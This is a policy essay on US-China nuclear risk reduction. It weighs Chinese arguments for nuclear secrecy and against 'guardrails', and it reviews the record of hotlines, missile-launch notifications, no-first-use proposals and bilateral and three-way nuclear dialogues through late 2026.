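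Wu replies in *Certainty of Uncertainty* that overestimates of a nuclear force can be stabilising. By the mid-1970s China had about 25 DF-3 missiles, which needed some four hours to prepare for launch. The United States and the Soviet Union nevertheless began to believe that China could retaliate. Chinese leaders became confident of this only about ten years later, when their troops could launch without outside technical support. Until then, both sides had a reason for restraint, because foreign leaders assumed that every missile they saw would work, while Chinese leaders knew that some might not.

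That is a clever argument about crisis stability, but it does not address the arms race. An American president who overestimates China's arsenal may be less willing to attack it, but the overestimate will also give the Pentagon a better case for building more weapons. This risk was small when the uncertainty concerned 25 missiles, but it is larger now that the Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Niu notes that senior American officials have publicly discussed deploying more warheads. The United States could then aim the extra warheads at Chinese silos, which would undo some of the safety that secrecy was supposed to provide.

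Wu also argues that the wildest estimates were careless, because anyone could check them against China's supply of nuclear material. In 2013, Wu used estimates that China had 1.8 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium and 16 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. At 4 kilograms of plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium per weapon, that was enough plutonium for 450 warheads and uranium for 640. Allowing for a reserve, Wu arrived at roughly 200 to 300 warheads.

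This was a good answer to a claim of 3,000 warheads. It is less reassuring now, because 620 warheads, the current estimate, would need more plutonium than Wu's figures allow. Either China has made more, or it had more in 2013 than outsiders thought, or its warheads need less. Niu reports that Chinese experts still think the limited supply makes 1,000 warheads by 2030 unlikely. Outsiders can't test that claim while Beijing says so little about how much material it has.

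### Disclosures that would not expose a launcher

Transparency does not have to mean handing over a list of targets. Wu's chapter in Li and Zhao's book separates the facts that could hurt China's deterrent from those that would not:

- **Harmful:** the exact number of weapons, where China stores and deploys them, the precise range and accuracy of its missiles, and their trajectories and guidance systems.
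- **Harmless or even helpful:** the rough size of the arsenal, the names of missiles under development, and the fact that China has tested them.

News of a successful test can strengthen deterrence, because it shows a possible attacker that the missile works. Wu proposes a white paper on China's nuclear forces that would give an upper limit on warheads, name every type of nuclear weapon and identify the missiles that carry only conventional warheads. China would also use it to announce that it has stopped producing nuclear material for weapons. Niu would like Beijing to make clear that the new silos do not mean a shift to launching on warning, and that its short-range missiles are not nuclear.

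Some Chinese scholars expect greater transparency to win China nothing. Chen Zhou argues that until China and the United States trust each other more, Western governments would keep using transparency to criticise and contain China however much it disclosed. Xu Hui and Han Xiaofeng believe Washington demands transparency expecting Beijing to refuse, so that it can use the refusal to discredit China. There is some evidence for their suspicion. Guo Rui found that whether leading Western media recognised China's military openness depended on how friendly their home countries were to China, and was not positively related to how much China's openness had improved.

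This is a reason to expect little gratitude for disclosure, but it does not imply that disclosure would make Chinese missiles easier to destroy. Limited disclosure could also help China even if American politicians ignored it, because military planners would have to guess less.

A more practical drawback of a published limit is that China may later want to exceed it. Wu suggested 300 or 500 warheads, and China has since passed both figures. If Beijing had adopted either limit, it would have had to restrain its buildup, revise the limit or break its word. A government that is unsure how large a force it will need has reason to avoid naming a limit, whether or not it fears attack. The same uncertainty would make a limit most useful to a foreign government.

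Saying which missiles are nuclear could also put China's conventional missiles in more danger, because an American commander who can't tell whether a missile is nuclear may hesitate to bomb it. But that uncertainty adds to the problem of entanglement, because the commander might destroy a nuclear missile by mistake. For a country that promises never to use nuclear weapons first, removing that risk would probably be worth some extra danger to its conventional forces.

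Notice of missile tests should be the easiest disclosure for China to make. Wu recommended announcing most strategic tests only afterwards, because advance notice helps foreign ships and aircraft observe them. But in September 2024 China notified the United States and several other countries before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific, and it did so without revealing where it hides its other missiles.

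## Preventing crises or managing them: the Chinese case against guardrails

The case for secrecy gives Beijing little reason to avoid a hotline, but Chinese officials object to hotlines and similar measures for other reasons. They say that preventing crises matters more than managing them, and that Washington wants help managing crises that its own conduct creates.

Crisis prevention means removing the causes of a confrontation, while crisis management means controlling one that has begun. If a Chinese fighter intercepted an American surveillance aircraft flying along the Chinese coast, for example, rules on how close the two may fly and a telephone line in case they collide would help to manage the danger. American officials call such measures "guardrails". Prevention, as Beijing understands it, would mean that the American aircraft stayed away.

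Breaking Defense reports that Li Shangfu, then China's defence minister, told a conference in Singapore in June 2023 that China already had codes for air and sea encounters with many countries, but asked why the incidents all happened near China. He said the best remedy was for other countries' ships and aircraft to keep their distance, and told those countries to "mind your own business". The foreign ministry had made the same argument in 2016, after the Pentagon complained that a Chinese aircraft had come within 15 metres of an American reconnaissance aircraft off the island of Hainan. According to the South China Morning Post, the ministry's spokesperson demanded an immediate end to such reconnaissance to prevent similar incidents.

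Other officials have made the complaint about American policy more broadly. Haenle (2021), in *Why the U.S. and Chinese Militaries Aren't Talking Much Anymore*, quotes a defence ministry spokesperson who said Washington should not claim to want a hotline while it kept adding forces in the region. In March 2023, Foreign Minister Qin Gang said that if the United States kept speeding down the wrong path, "no amount of guardrails can prevent derailing", in the translation Tencent News carried.

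The Chinese argument for preventing crises rather than managing them has considerable merit, since keeping the two sides' aircraft apart would prevent collisions. But the two governments disagree about what causes their crises. Beijing would blame American surveillance flights and arms sales to Taiwan, while Washington would blame reckless Chinese interceptions and military pressure on the island. They would have to settle much of that dispute before they could agree on how to prevent a crisis, but they can set up a telephone line while each still blames the other.

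It is also doubtful that Beijing wants to prevent every crisis. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland 2026) cites published work by Chinese experts that treats crises as chances to show resolve and gain negotiating leverage.

### Seat belts for a speeding driver

Qin's remark implies that guardrails are not enough. A stronger objection is that they do harm, because a driver who feels safe will drive faster. The best-known version compares hotlines to seat belts. It goes back at least to 15 January 2014, when Kurt Campbell, until recently the State Department's senior official for East Asia, said the Chinese military saw agreements with American forces as "giving seatbelts to speeders", as Gertz (2014) reported in *Inside the Ring*. He said this was because China wanted American forces to operate less often near its coast, and agreed rules would give them more confidence there.

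The phrase is weak evidence of what Chinese officers think, because Campbell was an American describing Chinese views, as are Freeman and McFarland, who borrowed it for their title. Haenle's 2021 conversations with Chinese security experts are better evidence. Some Chinese scholars saw talks about military operations as an unwelcome endorsement of what American forces were doing. Some also thought that contact could weaken Chinese deterrence by reducing uncertainty. Others wanted the talks to resume, including Yang Yi, a former head of strategic studies at China's National Defense University.

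Economists call the problem moral hazard, meaning that people protected against a risk may take more of it. For the idea to apply here, a hotline or a code of conduct must make American commanders more willing to operate close to China. The United States must also gain more from the protection than China does. And uncertainty about what might happen must already be restraining the Americans, because otherwise removing it would not change their behavior.

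The claim about who gains is mostly right. The encounters happen largely within China's exclusive economic zone, which reaches 200 nautical miles from its coast, and China does not routinely send surveillance aircraft along the coast of California. When Washington and Moscow agreed on rules for incidents at sea in 1972, each navy was shadowing the other's ships on the open ocean, so both stood to benefit. Beijing also disputes the right of foreign forces to gather intelligence in its zone, and a rule on how to fly there safely would imply that they have it.

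Elsewhere, China is the one operating near other countries' coasts. In 2023 Campbell, by then a White House official, urged Beijing to set up the kind of communication channels with Washington that China had been setting up with some of its neighbours, Delaney reported in the South China Morning Post. By the seat-belt argument, those channels would make it safer for Chinese ships to sail close to the neighbours. Beijing's interest in them suggests that it objects less to hotlines themselves than to the US operations near China that a hotline with Washington would make safer.

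### Would guardrails make Washington less careful?

Even if a hotline encouraged risk-taking, it could still make war less likely. In the invented example below, one flight in a thousand ends in a collision, far more than in reality, and a hotline halves the chance that a collision leads to fighting.

| | Flights a year | Collisions a year | Collisions that lead to fighting | Fighting, on average |
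| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No hotline | 1,000 | 1 | 1 in 10 | Every 10 years |
| Hotline, same amount of flying | 1,000 | 1 | 1 in 20 | Every 20 years |
| Hotline, half as much flying again | 1,500 | 1.5 | 1 in 20 | Every 13 years |
| Hotline, twice as much flying | 2,000 | 2 | 1 in 20 | Every 10 years |

The hotline would make fighting more likely only if the United States more than doubled its flights. If it increased them by 50 percent, the risk of fighting would still fall, but China would face more surveillance and more collisions. Beijing could reasonably dislike that outcome. So the claim that guardrails help American forces stay near China is easier to defend than the claim that they make war more likely, and it is probably closer to Beijing's objection.

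There is little direct evidence that hotlines create moral hazard. Neither Campbell nor Freeman and McFarland cite a case in which a hotline led American forces to operate closer to China, and events in 2023 suggest that uncertainty does not hold them back. The Pentagon had great trouble reaching senior Chinese defence officials that year, yet Ely Ratner, a senior Pentagon official, said in October that American forces would "continue to fly, sail, and operate" wherever international law allowed. Hong Kong Free Press (2023) reported his count of nearly 300 risky Chinese interceptions of American and allied aircraft in about two years. Washington might have flown even more with a working hotline. But it flies these missions to collect intelligence, and a hotline does not much change its need for intelligence.

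The argument is even weaker for arms sales to Taiwan. Washington agreed to sell Taiwan 150 F-16 fighters in 1992, six years before it had a presidential hotline with Beijing. A hotline would probably not make such a decision feel much safer, because Beijing usually responds by cutting off talks or imposing sanctions, which a hotline would not prevent.

### Accidents and uncertainty

In April 2001, an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China detained the American crew after they made an emergency landing on the island (Carnegie Endowment, 2009). Neither government had chosen the collision, but a Chinese official could truthfully say that it would not have happened if the Americans had stayed away.

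The Chinese case against guardrails is weaker for accidents that no policy provoked. In February 2023 a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, and Beijing said it was a civilian airship blown off course. By that account no American conduct had caused the crisis, yet China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the US military shot the balloon down. A faulty warning system or a missile fired by mistake would be more dangerous, and American restraint over Taiwan would not prevent either.

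A telephone call can also prevent a crisis. In autumn 2020 Beijing feared that President Trump might start a conflict before the American election. Freeman and McFarland describe how General Mark Milley, the top American officer, used the defence telephone link to reassure his Chinese counterpart. The United States had no plan to attack, so the danger came from Beijing's fear, which the call helped to remove.

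The effect of uncertainty depends on what governments are uncertain about. Two governments that don't know where a collision at sea might lead have reason to be careful, but uncertainty about whether the other has begun an attack gives each a reason to shoot first. Schelling's model describes this second kind of uncertainty, which is the kind that hotlines and launch notices mainly reduce. China could therefore keep American pilots uncertain about how its fighters will behave and still agree to explain an unexpected missile launch. The seat-belt argument has some force against rules for close encounters, but very little against measures to stop a mistaken nuclear attack.

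Uncertainty does not clearly favour China in the air either. The US National Defense University's *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* describes three major incidents over a decade in which Chinese forces manoeuvred aggressively to deter American surveillance. Ratner described an armed fighter that closed to 30 feet and stayed there for more than 15 minutes. In such encounters the Chinese pilot is the one taking the risks, and a hotline could embolden that pilot as easily as an American one. China may expect Washington to back down first because the waters matter more to Beijing, much as Yang Yuan argued about regional disputes. Neither side has backed down so far, which suggests that uncertainty does little to restrain either of them.

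In practice, Beijing has not rejected even the rules for close military encounters. The US and Chinese militaries agreed on such rules in 2014 and again reviewed how they were applying them after the May 2026 summit, according to China Daily (2026).

### What the 2025 white paper says about nuclear risks

China's State Council Information Office applied the argument about prevention to nuclear weapons in its November 2025 white paper. It put crisis prevention first and condemned the "hypocritical approach" of creating crises while calling for lower nuclear risks. It also said that nuclear-armed states differ too much in their forces, policies and security environments for any risk-reduction measures to apply to all of them.

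The white paper says each country should practise transparency "voluntarily" and according to its own conditions. The Union of Concerned Scientists concludes from the white paper that China will keep adopting risk-reduction measures, but only by choice and when they suit its circumstances.

Some measures do suit some forces better than others. An agreement to take missiles off high alert would change much for the United States and Russia, but less for a country that stores most of its warheads apart from its missiles. But the claim that no measure suits every country goes too far. The same white paper praises a glossary of nuclear terms that all five recognised nuclear powers compiled jointly. It also calls on every nuclear-armed state to reduce risks by abandoning deterrence based on first use, which is a universal measure.

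China's test of a long-range missile from a submarine in July 2026 showed the practical effect of keeping measures voluntary. American diplomats complained that China had not told every country concerned and had given those it did tell two hours' notice at most. According to CGTN's *China rejects US 'political manipulation' over missile test notification* (2026), Ambassador Li Chijiang replied that the notice was a goodwill gesture. The 1988 agreement requires Washington and Moscow to give each other at least 24 hours' notice. Voluntary notice has no such minimum, so Beijing can decide each time whom to tell and when. In *The PRC’s Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, Mokry (2025) sees a wider pattern in which China uses risk reduction to look responsible without accepting the same constraints as others.

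The Union of Concerned Scientists explains why many such measures have looked counterproductive to Beijing. China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, so it believes it poses little risk of starting a nuclear war. On that view, most measures would add little safety while making its ability to retaliate less secure. But a country that sincerely intends to keep this promise could still launch nuclear weapons because it mistakenly believed it was under nuclear attack. That danger will grow if China becomes able to launch on warning, as US intelligence expects.

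### No first use as the alternative

China instead proposes that the five recognised nuclear powers promise not to use nuclear weapons first against one another. It made the promise alone in 1964, on the day of its first nuclear test, and at a United Nations session in 1982 it proposed that the others join it. Under its latest detailed proposal, a working paper of July 2024, the promise could be either a treaty or a political statement. In October 2026, according to Xinhua, Li Chijiang again called for early treaty negotiations.

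Dai Huaicheng, secretary-general of the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, argues in IISS's *Evaluating Current Arms-control Proposals* (2024) that if all five nuclear-weapon states promised not to use nuclear weapons first, nuclear war among them would never break out. The United States and Russia might also give up their plans to launch on warning. Dai's conclusion about war follows if every government keeps its word and every warning system works, because no state would then have a nuclear attack to respond to. But the promise does nothing to stop a false alarm, so it would work better alongside hotlines and launch notices than in place of them.

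The American objection is partly about trust. Mallory Stewart, then the State Department's senior official for arms control, asked how China could base its policy on a declaration alone while developing forces that seemed inconsistent with it. Stewart said in the Arms Control Association's *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control* that Washington would discuss the idea but wanted its own risk-reduction proposals discussed alongside it.

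The other part of the objection is that the pledge can't be verified beforehand, because only a war would test it. Zhao (2026), in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, reports that American strategists expect Beijing to threaten nuclear escalation if it is losing a conventional war, whatever it says in peacetime.

China's practice of storing warheads apart from missiles is some evidence that it does not intend to strike first. Mount (2024), in *No First Use Can Still Help to Reduce US-China Nuclear Risks*, calls this a costly signal because it slowed any launch and left the force easier to destroy. A government planning to strike first would have been unlikely to accept those drawbacks. But the Pentagon now believes that China keeps some of its forces at higher readiness, and Mount notes that it also expects many of the new silo and submarine missiles to be ready to launch on warning. None of this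 breaks China's no-first-use pledge, since launching on warning of a real attack is still retaliation. But as China makes its deterrent harder to destroy, it also gives up the best visible evidence for that pledge.

Verification cannot be Washington's only objection to a no-first-use pledge, though. In 1998 the United States and China declared that they would not target their nuclear weapons at each other, a promise that neither could verify and either could reverse within minutes. Washington was willing to make an unverifiable promise when it had to give up almost nothing. It would give up much more with a no-first-use pledge, because of its commitments to allies. American policy has lately moved further from such a pledge. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) quotes the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, as seeking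 "rationally employable, limited options" for managing nuclear escalation.

An essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists replies that American doubts are a reason to talk, since Washington could use negotiations to press China for a better policy. That is a good answer to anyone who would dismiss the proposal outright, but China must also be willing to talk. An American official told the Washington Times (2024) that diplomats in Geneva got no response when they asked their Chinese counterparts about entering arms talks that summer.

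### Restraint by the largest powers

Beijing also wants the countries with the most weapons to show restraint first. In October 2026 Li Chijiang called for an end to global missile defences and to the deployment of strategic weapons close to other nuclear-armed states. Li also told the state with the largest arsenal to make drastic cuts instead of pursuing "the world's most robust, credible and modern nuclear deterrent", as worded in Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026). He seems to have meant the United States, although by most estimates Russia has more warheads. Xinhua reported that in the same debate Li rejected three-way disarmament talks with Washington and Moscow as unfair, unreasonable and unworkable.

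A month later Xi, Trump and Putin agreed to a three-way dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The two positions are compatible, because the dialogue commits nobody to cutting weapons and the leaders' joint statement set out no steps for managing the risks. Trump told Fox News that when he asked the Chinese to stop building, they asked whether he would cut 2,000 American weapons. That would leave the United States with a military stockpile of about 1,700 warheads, still nearly three times China's. Xi repeated the usual call to abolish nuclear weapons. But he left out China's traditional condition that the other two make deep cuts before it will negotiate on arms control, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). If the omission was deliberate, Beijing may be willing to discuss its own forces earlier than its diplomats have said.

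## China's record on hotlines, notifications and nuclear talks

China has joined many hotlines, notification arrangements and nuclear talks since the 1990s, most recently the three-way dialogue that Xi accepted in November 2026. Its conduct in them is a fair test of the Chinese arguments. If Beijing believes that trust has to come first, it should accept such measures when relations are good and abandon them when relations are bad. If it believes that secrecy protects a weak force, it should refuse only the measures that help an attacker find or count its weapons. If it believes that guardrails encourage American forces to come closer, it should be most reluctant to accept hotlines and rules for encounters near its coast.

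| Mechanism | Date | Use | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Presidential hotline with Washington | 1998 | Talks on India's nuclear tests in 1998; refusal of a call in 1999 | Little effect in the crises of 1999 and 2001 |
| Defence telephone link with Washington | 2008 | American reassurance in 2020 and 2021; refusal of a call in 2023 | Works when Beijing wants to talk |
| Launch-notification agreement with Moscow | 2009 | Advance notice of missile and space launches | Ten-year extension in 2020 |
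| Memoranda with Washington on military activities and encounters | 2014 | Voluntary notices; rules for ships and aircraft | Risky interceptions continued |
| Notice of a Pacific missile test | September 2024 | Notice to Washington and several others | Pentagon welcomed it |
| Notice of a submarine missile test | July 2026 | Two hours' notice at most | Washington asked for regular notice |
| Unofficial nuclear dialogue | 2005–2019 | Regular meetings of experts | Pentagon ended its funding |
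| Official arms control consultation | November 2023 | One meeting | China suspended the talks in July 2024 |
| Memorandum on crisis communication | September 2026 | None yet | Both armed forces promised to conclude it soon |
| Three-way nuclear dialogue | November 2026 | None yet | No date for a meeting by 25 November |

### Hotlines

Presidents Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin agreed on a hotline in October 1997, at the summit that produced the "constructive strategic partnership", and their governments signed the agreement in April 1998. The timing fits the Chinese view that technical measures follow good political relations. The next month, the two presidents used the line to discuss India's nuclear tests, which both opposed.

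A year later American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which Washington said was a mistake. Clinton tried to telephone Jiang to apologise, but Jiang refused to speak to him for several days.

The hotline did not help in April 2001 either, when the American EP-3 and the Chinese fighter collided near Hainan. About twelve hours passed before a senior Chinese diplomat met the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, who had been trying to reach Chinese officials by telephone. Diplomats settled the matter face to face. China released the 24 crew members after eleven days, once Prueher delivered a letter saying that the United States was "very sorry" for the Chinese pilot's death.

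The seat-belt argument gives Beijing a reason for this kind of silence. If Beijing always answered at once, a collision would be less dangerous for Washington, and American commanders might worry less about the next one. But there is little evidence that Chinese leaders stayed silent for this reason. They may have been unsure what had happened or what to say.

The two defence ministries set up their own telephone link in 2008, after several years of American requests. One side asks for a call and the other decides whether to accept it. Neither keeps staff on standby to answer. In 2015 the two militaries agreed on procedures for using the link in a crisis.

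The link was most useful when relations were very bad. General Mark Milley called General Li Zuocheng in October 2020 to reassure him that the United States was not about to attack, a few months after the two governments had closed each other's consulates in Houston and Chengdu. Milley called Li again in January 2021, after a mob had stormed the US Capitol. These calls are the best evidence against the claim that such measures need trust, because Li could want that reassurance even if he distrusted American intentions.

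At other times Beijing cut contact. In August 2022 it cancelled three sets of military talks, including regular meetings on safety at sea, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 it refused the American call about the balloon, and China's defence ministry said that shooting the balloon down had not created a proper atmosphere for dialogue.

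That explanation closely matches the trust-first argument and shows its flaw. A crisis nearly always spoils the atmosphere, so a hotline that requires a good atmosphere will fail when people need it most. Washington was not entirely consistent either. Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing because of the balloon, although he met Wang Yi in Munich two weeks later.

American sanctions on China's defence minister, Li Shangfu, were another obstacle to military talks in 2023. Washington had imposed them in 2018, before he became minister. Beijing cited the sanctions when Li refused to meet the American defence secretary in Singapore in June 2023. American officials said the sanctions did not prevent an official meeting. Beijing dismissed Li in October, and military talks resumed after Biden and Xi met in California the following month.

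In these few cases, Chinese leaders took American calls when they feared an attack and refused them when they were angry. The hotlines may therefore be more useful in a false alarm than the refusals suggest. But if Beijing didn't answer during a Taiwan crisis, an American president could not tell whether it was preparing for war or showing displeasure.

China has also complained of unanswered messages. In 2021 it told the United Nations that satellites from the American company SpaceX had twice come dangerously close to its space station. It later said that Chinese authorities had emailed the American side several times without getting a reply, while Washington said it knew of no attempt to make contact. Whichever account is right, Beijing evidently wanted a working channel when its own astronauts were in danger.

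The Chinese and US armed forces promised a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention in September 2026, at the same time as their governments agreed on the AI incident channel. It would be the two countries' first new agreement on military crisis communication since 2015. In October the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported that China was ready to widen its military dialogue with the United States and improve how the two sides handle their differences.

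### Notice of missile launches and military activities

Chinese officials insist that transparency should be voluntary, but China has accepted an obligation to notify Russia before certain launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets. The two countries signed the agreement, which places the same obligation on Russia, in October 2009 and extended it for ten years in December 2020.

This agreement counts against the idea that launch notices endanger a small force, because Russia has more warheads than the United States and could also use what it learns. It supports the argument about trust much better, though trust may not be the whole explanation. China and Russia share a border of more than 4,000 kilometres and both test missiles over land, so each has a practical reason to worry about a stray missile or a launch that looks like an attack.

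Notification between China and the United States has remained voluntary. During President Obama's visit to Beijing in November 2014, the two countries announced two memoranda, neither of which requires China to give notice of missile launches. One provides for voluntary notice of major military activities, such as new defence policies and exercises. The other sets rules for ships that meet at close range, and the two militaries added rules for aircraft in 2015.

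The rules for encounters are hard to reconcile with the seat-belt argument. In August 2014 a Chinese fighter flew dangerously close to an American patrol aircraft near Hainan, and within three months Beijing agreed to rules for encounters with American forces in the same area. The Pentagon later counted nearly 300 risky interceptions, which suggests that Chinese pilots did not always follow the rules. But Beijing could easily have refused the rules if it had believed that they mainly helped American forces to stay near its coast.

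China's long-range tests over the Pacific are rare. Perry World House counts three, in the 1980s, in 2024 and in July 2026. China's voluntary notice varied widely for the last two. In September 2024 it notified the Pentagon in advance, and the Pentagon publicly welcomed the notice as a way to prevent misperception. Japan's government said it had received none. In July 2026, according to the United States, China gave the countries it notified at most two hours' notice.

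Two hours' notice should be ample to stop an officer at a warning centre from mistaking a test for an attack, provided that the message reaches the right office. It may not be enough to clear ships and aircraft out of the way.

Short notice also gives foreign forces less time to come and watch, which is why Wu preferred to announce most tests afterwards. A ship at 30 knots covers about 110 kilometres in two hours but more than 1,300 in a day. Washington and Moscow give each other 24 hours' notice, in which a surveillance ship could reach many places where a missile might land. In this respect the July test fits the Chinese argument about transparency.

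China probably gained little from the shorter warning, however. An aircraft flying at 800 kilometres an hour could still cover 1,600 kilometres in two hours. The shorter warning also did not hide the test from the United States, whose observation Beijing probably minds most. State Department spokesperson Tommy Pigott said the United States had tracked the whole flight until the missile fell into the South Pacific, the Russian news agency Sputnik reported.

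Pigott called on China to join substantive arms control talks and to commit to giving regular notice of all its intercontinental missile and space launches, as the other four recognised nuclear powers had done. China has never joined the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary 2002 arrangement whose members, including the other four powers, promise to announce such launches in advance.

China tests most of its missiles over its own territory, so regular notices would cover much more than its occasional Pacific tests. The Pentagon counted about 135 Chinese ballistic-missile launches in 2021, but most were of shorter-range missiles, which Pigott's proposal would not cover. A Chinese planner could reasonably fear that regular notices of intercontinental launches would help other countries track each new missile design from one test to the next with their sensors.

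The fear of exposing hidden missiles hardly applies to space rockets. China launches dozens of them a year from well-known sites, and American satellites can see every launch. Notifying Washington would reveal nothing about how to destroy a hidden missile. China already promises to notify Russia of its space launches, so secrecy cannot explain why it does not promise the United States the same. The reason may be mistrust.

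The dispute continued in August, when the United States and several other countries complained in a statement at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that recent Pacific tests had not followed "standard practices" for advance notice. China's foreign ministry replied that the statement was motivated only by politics, according to People's Daily Online's *China urges relevant countries to stop abusing multilateral arms control mechanisms* (2026). Beijing could fairly add that it had never agreed to those practices. But by giving some notice in both 2024 and 2026, it had accepted that a missile test across an ocean calls for a warning. The countries still disagree about how early the warning should come, who should receive it and whether Beijing is obliged to give it.

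### Who broke off the talks

American organisers of nuclear dialogues often complain that their Chinese counterparts are not proactive enough. In the Brookings essay, Li Bin replies that the Chinese have more reason to complain, because Washington has repeatedly obstructed the talks. His first example is the withdrawn invitation to the Nevada test site.

Li next cites the exchange programme between US and Chinese weapons laboratories, which stopped after the congressional Cox Report alleged espionage in 1999. Chinese nuclear scientists then found it harder to get visas even for other meetings. Scientists on both sides tried to revive the programme under Presidents Bush and Obama. They failed, Li writes, because Washington would not acknowledge that the earlier exchanges had been "mutually beneficial".

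Li also cites the Bush administration's request in 2001 to drop strategic stability from an unofficial conference in Monterey, California. The conference continued until 2016, but on other subjects, such as nuclear proliferation. Li's last example is the sanctions, including visa bans, that Washington imposed in September 2018 on the Chinese military's Equipment Development Department and its leaders for buying Russian arms. Li says the department and its units supply much of the expertise for talks on strategic stability.

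These cases support the Chinese complaint to different degrees. The United States plainly refused the 2001 request to discuss strategic stability, and the withdrawn invitation broke a promise of reciprocity. The other two cases had causes outside the talks. Almost any nuclear power would restrict access to its laboratories if it thought a visitor's government had stolen its warhead designs, whether or not it was right. The 2018 sanctions were meant to punish Russia's customers. Some technical cooperation also survived. The United States helped China build a nuclear security training centre, which opened in Beijing in 2016.

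Li does not mention China's own cancellations. Presidents Hu Jintao and George W. Bush agreed in 2006 that General Jing Zhiyuan, the commander of China's missile force, would visit the headquarters of American nuclear forces, but Jing never went. Beijing also suspended military exchanges in 2008 and 2010 because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

The most sustained nuclear discussions were unofficial. Diplomats call talks between governments Track 1, talks between outside experts Track 2, and talks that include both officials and experts Track 1.5. *U.S.-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogue* (Cossa, Lavoy and colleagues, 2006) describes one unofficial series, which began in Honolulu in August 2005 with support from a Pentagon agency. The Americans were mostly academics, while the Chinese group also included military officers. All the participants spoke for themselves, not their governments.

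The Honolulu meeting let each side explain its views on nuclear weapons, which a hotline cannot do. A month earlier, General Zhu Chenghu had told foreign journalists that China might use nuclear weapons first in a war over Taiwan. The Chinese participants rejected this repeatedly and emphatically. The Americans said China's nuclear forces did not much worry them because China had declined to enter an arms race, its modernisation was slow, and they did not fear a surprise attack. They warned that their view would change if these conditions changed, so a Chinese official who read the account of the meeting could have foreseen some of the later American reaction to the missile silos.

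The Pentagon stopped funding the dialogue in 2019, after American officials had grown frustrated that unofficial meetings did not lead to regular official ones. This supports the Chinese complaint well because Washington closed a channel that Chinese experts were still willing to use. Only two years earlier, Chinese participants had proposed regular talks on strategic stability between foreign and defence officials. The Americans also had some grounds for impatience, since an official dialogue begun in 2011 on nuclear weapons, missile defence, space and cyberspace had lapsed during Trump's first term.

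### One meeting in 2023

In November 2021 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Biden and Xi had agreed to look at pursuing talks on strategic stability. Officials did not hold such talks until 6 November 2023, when Sun Xiaobo, the head of arms control at China's foreign ministry, met Mallory Stewart of the State Department in Washington. The Americans asked for more openness about China's nuclear forces and for practical steps to reduce risks.

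There was no second meeting. In July 2024 China announced that it was suspending the talks and, as the Arms Control Association notes, cited American arms transfers to Taiwan. The Chinese foreign ministry said the United States would have to respect China's core interests and create the necessary conditions for dialogue.

This looks like the clearest case of Beijing putting political relations first, but American arms sales cannot explain the whole sequence. Washington approved a $500 million sale to Taiwan in August 2023, and Sun still visited less than three months later. November 2023 was different because Xi was about to meet Biden in California. The meeting of experts may have been part of the preparations for that summit. If so, Beijing had less need of it afterwards.

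Beijing was also selective about what it suspended. On 10 September 2024, less than two months after Beijing broke off the arms control talks, the Chinese general responsible for operations in the South China Sea spoke by video with the head of American forces in the Pacific. Two weeks later, China notified Washington of its missile test. These contacts suggest that the dispute over Taiwan had not made technical cooperation impossible. Beijing apparently withholds formal arms control talks to punish Washington but keeps up some military contacts because it finds them useful.

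### Beijing's conditions in October 2026

Trump pressed for three-way arms control talks with Russia during Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. Over the following weeks, Chinese officials gave different answers depending on who was speaking and to whom.

The harshest criticism came from Sun Xiaobo, who said at the United Nations on 8 October that the United States was obsessed with "absolute strategic advantages" and that its conduct was the fundamental cause of the stalemate in multilateral arms control. According to Xinhua's *Chinese envoy blasts U.S. obsession with absolute strategic advantages at UNGA* (2026), his examples included spending on nuclear forces, Golden Dome, deploying weapons near other nuclear-armed states, and the nuclear protection of American allies. Sun also accused Washington of repeatedly withdrawing from treaties.

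A week later the Chinese embassy in Washington was more encouraging. According to Sputnik, it said China was open to arms control consultations with the United States, but Washington had to respect China's key interests and create the conditions for resuming them. On 16 October, according to Xinhua, Li Chijiang turned down three-way disarmament talks only for "this stage", which leaves room for a different answer later.

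The embassy's condition was almost the same as the foreign ministry's in July 2024. By October 2026, Xi and Trump had met twice and agreed on a formula for the whole relationship and several practical measures, but Beijing still wanted Washington to create better conditions. This casts some doubt on the claim that better relations lead to technical talks, unless Beijing meant something specific that it did not name and Washington had not yet done.

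The condition did not stop all discussion of nuclear weapons either. The Arms Control Association reports that American and Chinese officials held quiet talks on the sidelines of international meetings in 2026 about Washington's allegation that China had resumed nuclear testing. China had its own reason to answer the allegation, which may be why it did not wait for a better atmosphere.

### The Shenzhen declaration

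On 19 November 2026 Xi hosted Trump and Putin in Shenzhen for the first meeting between the leaders of the three countries. Their joint declaration has four points, and nuclear weapons come last, after United Nations reform, fuel supplies and the International Criminal Court. In Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), the leaders repeat that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

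Reagan and Gorbachev first used the sentence about nuclear war in 1985, and all five recognised nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022, a few weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. The declaration added a promise of dialogue without a timetable, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) points out, and did not mention negotiations on reducing arsenals. Putin acknowledged that it set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, called the sentence about nuclear war positive but said "we need much more than rhetoric".

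The declaration also commits the three leaders to maintaining "strategic stability and international security", without defining either. Xi had previously used "strategic stability" to refer to weapons in his dealings with Putin and to the whole relationship in his dealings with Trump. All three leaders signed the same wording, which each can still interpret in his own way.

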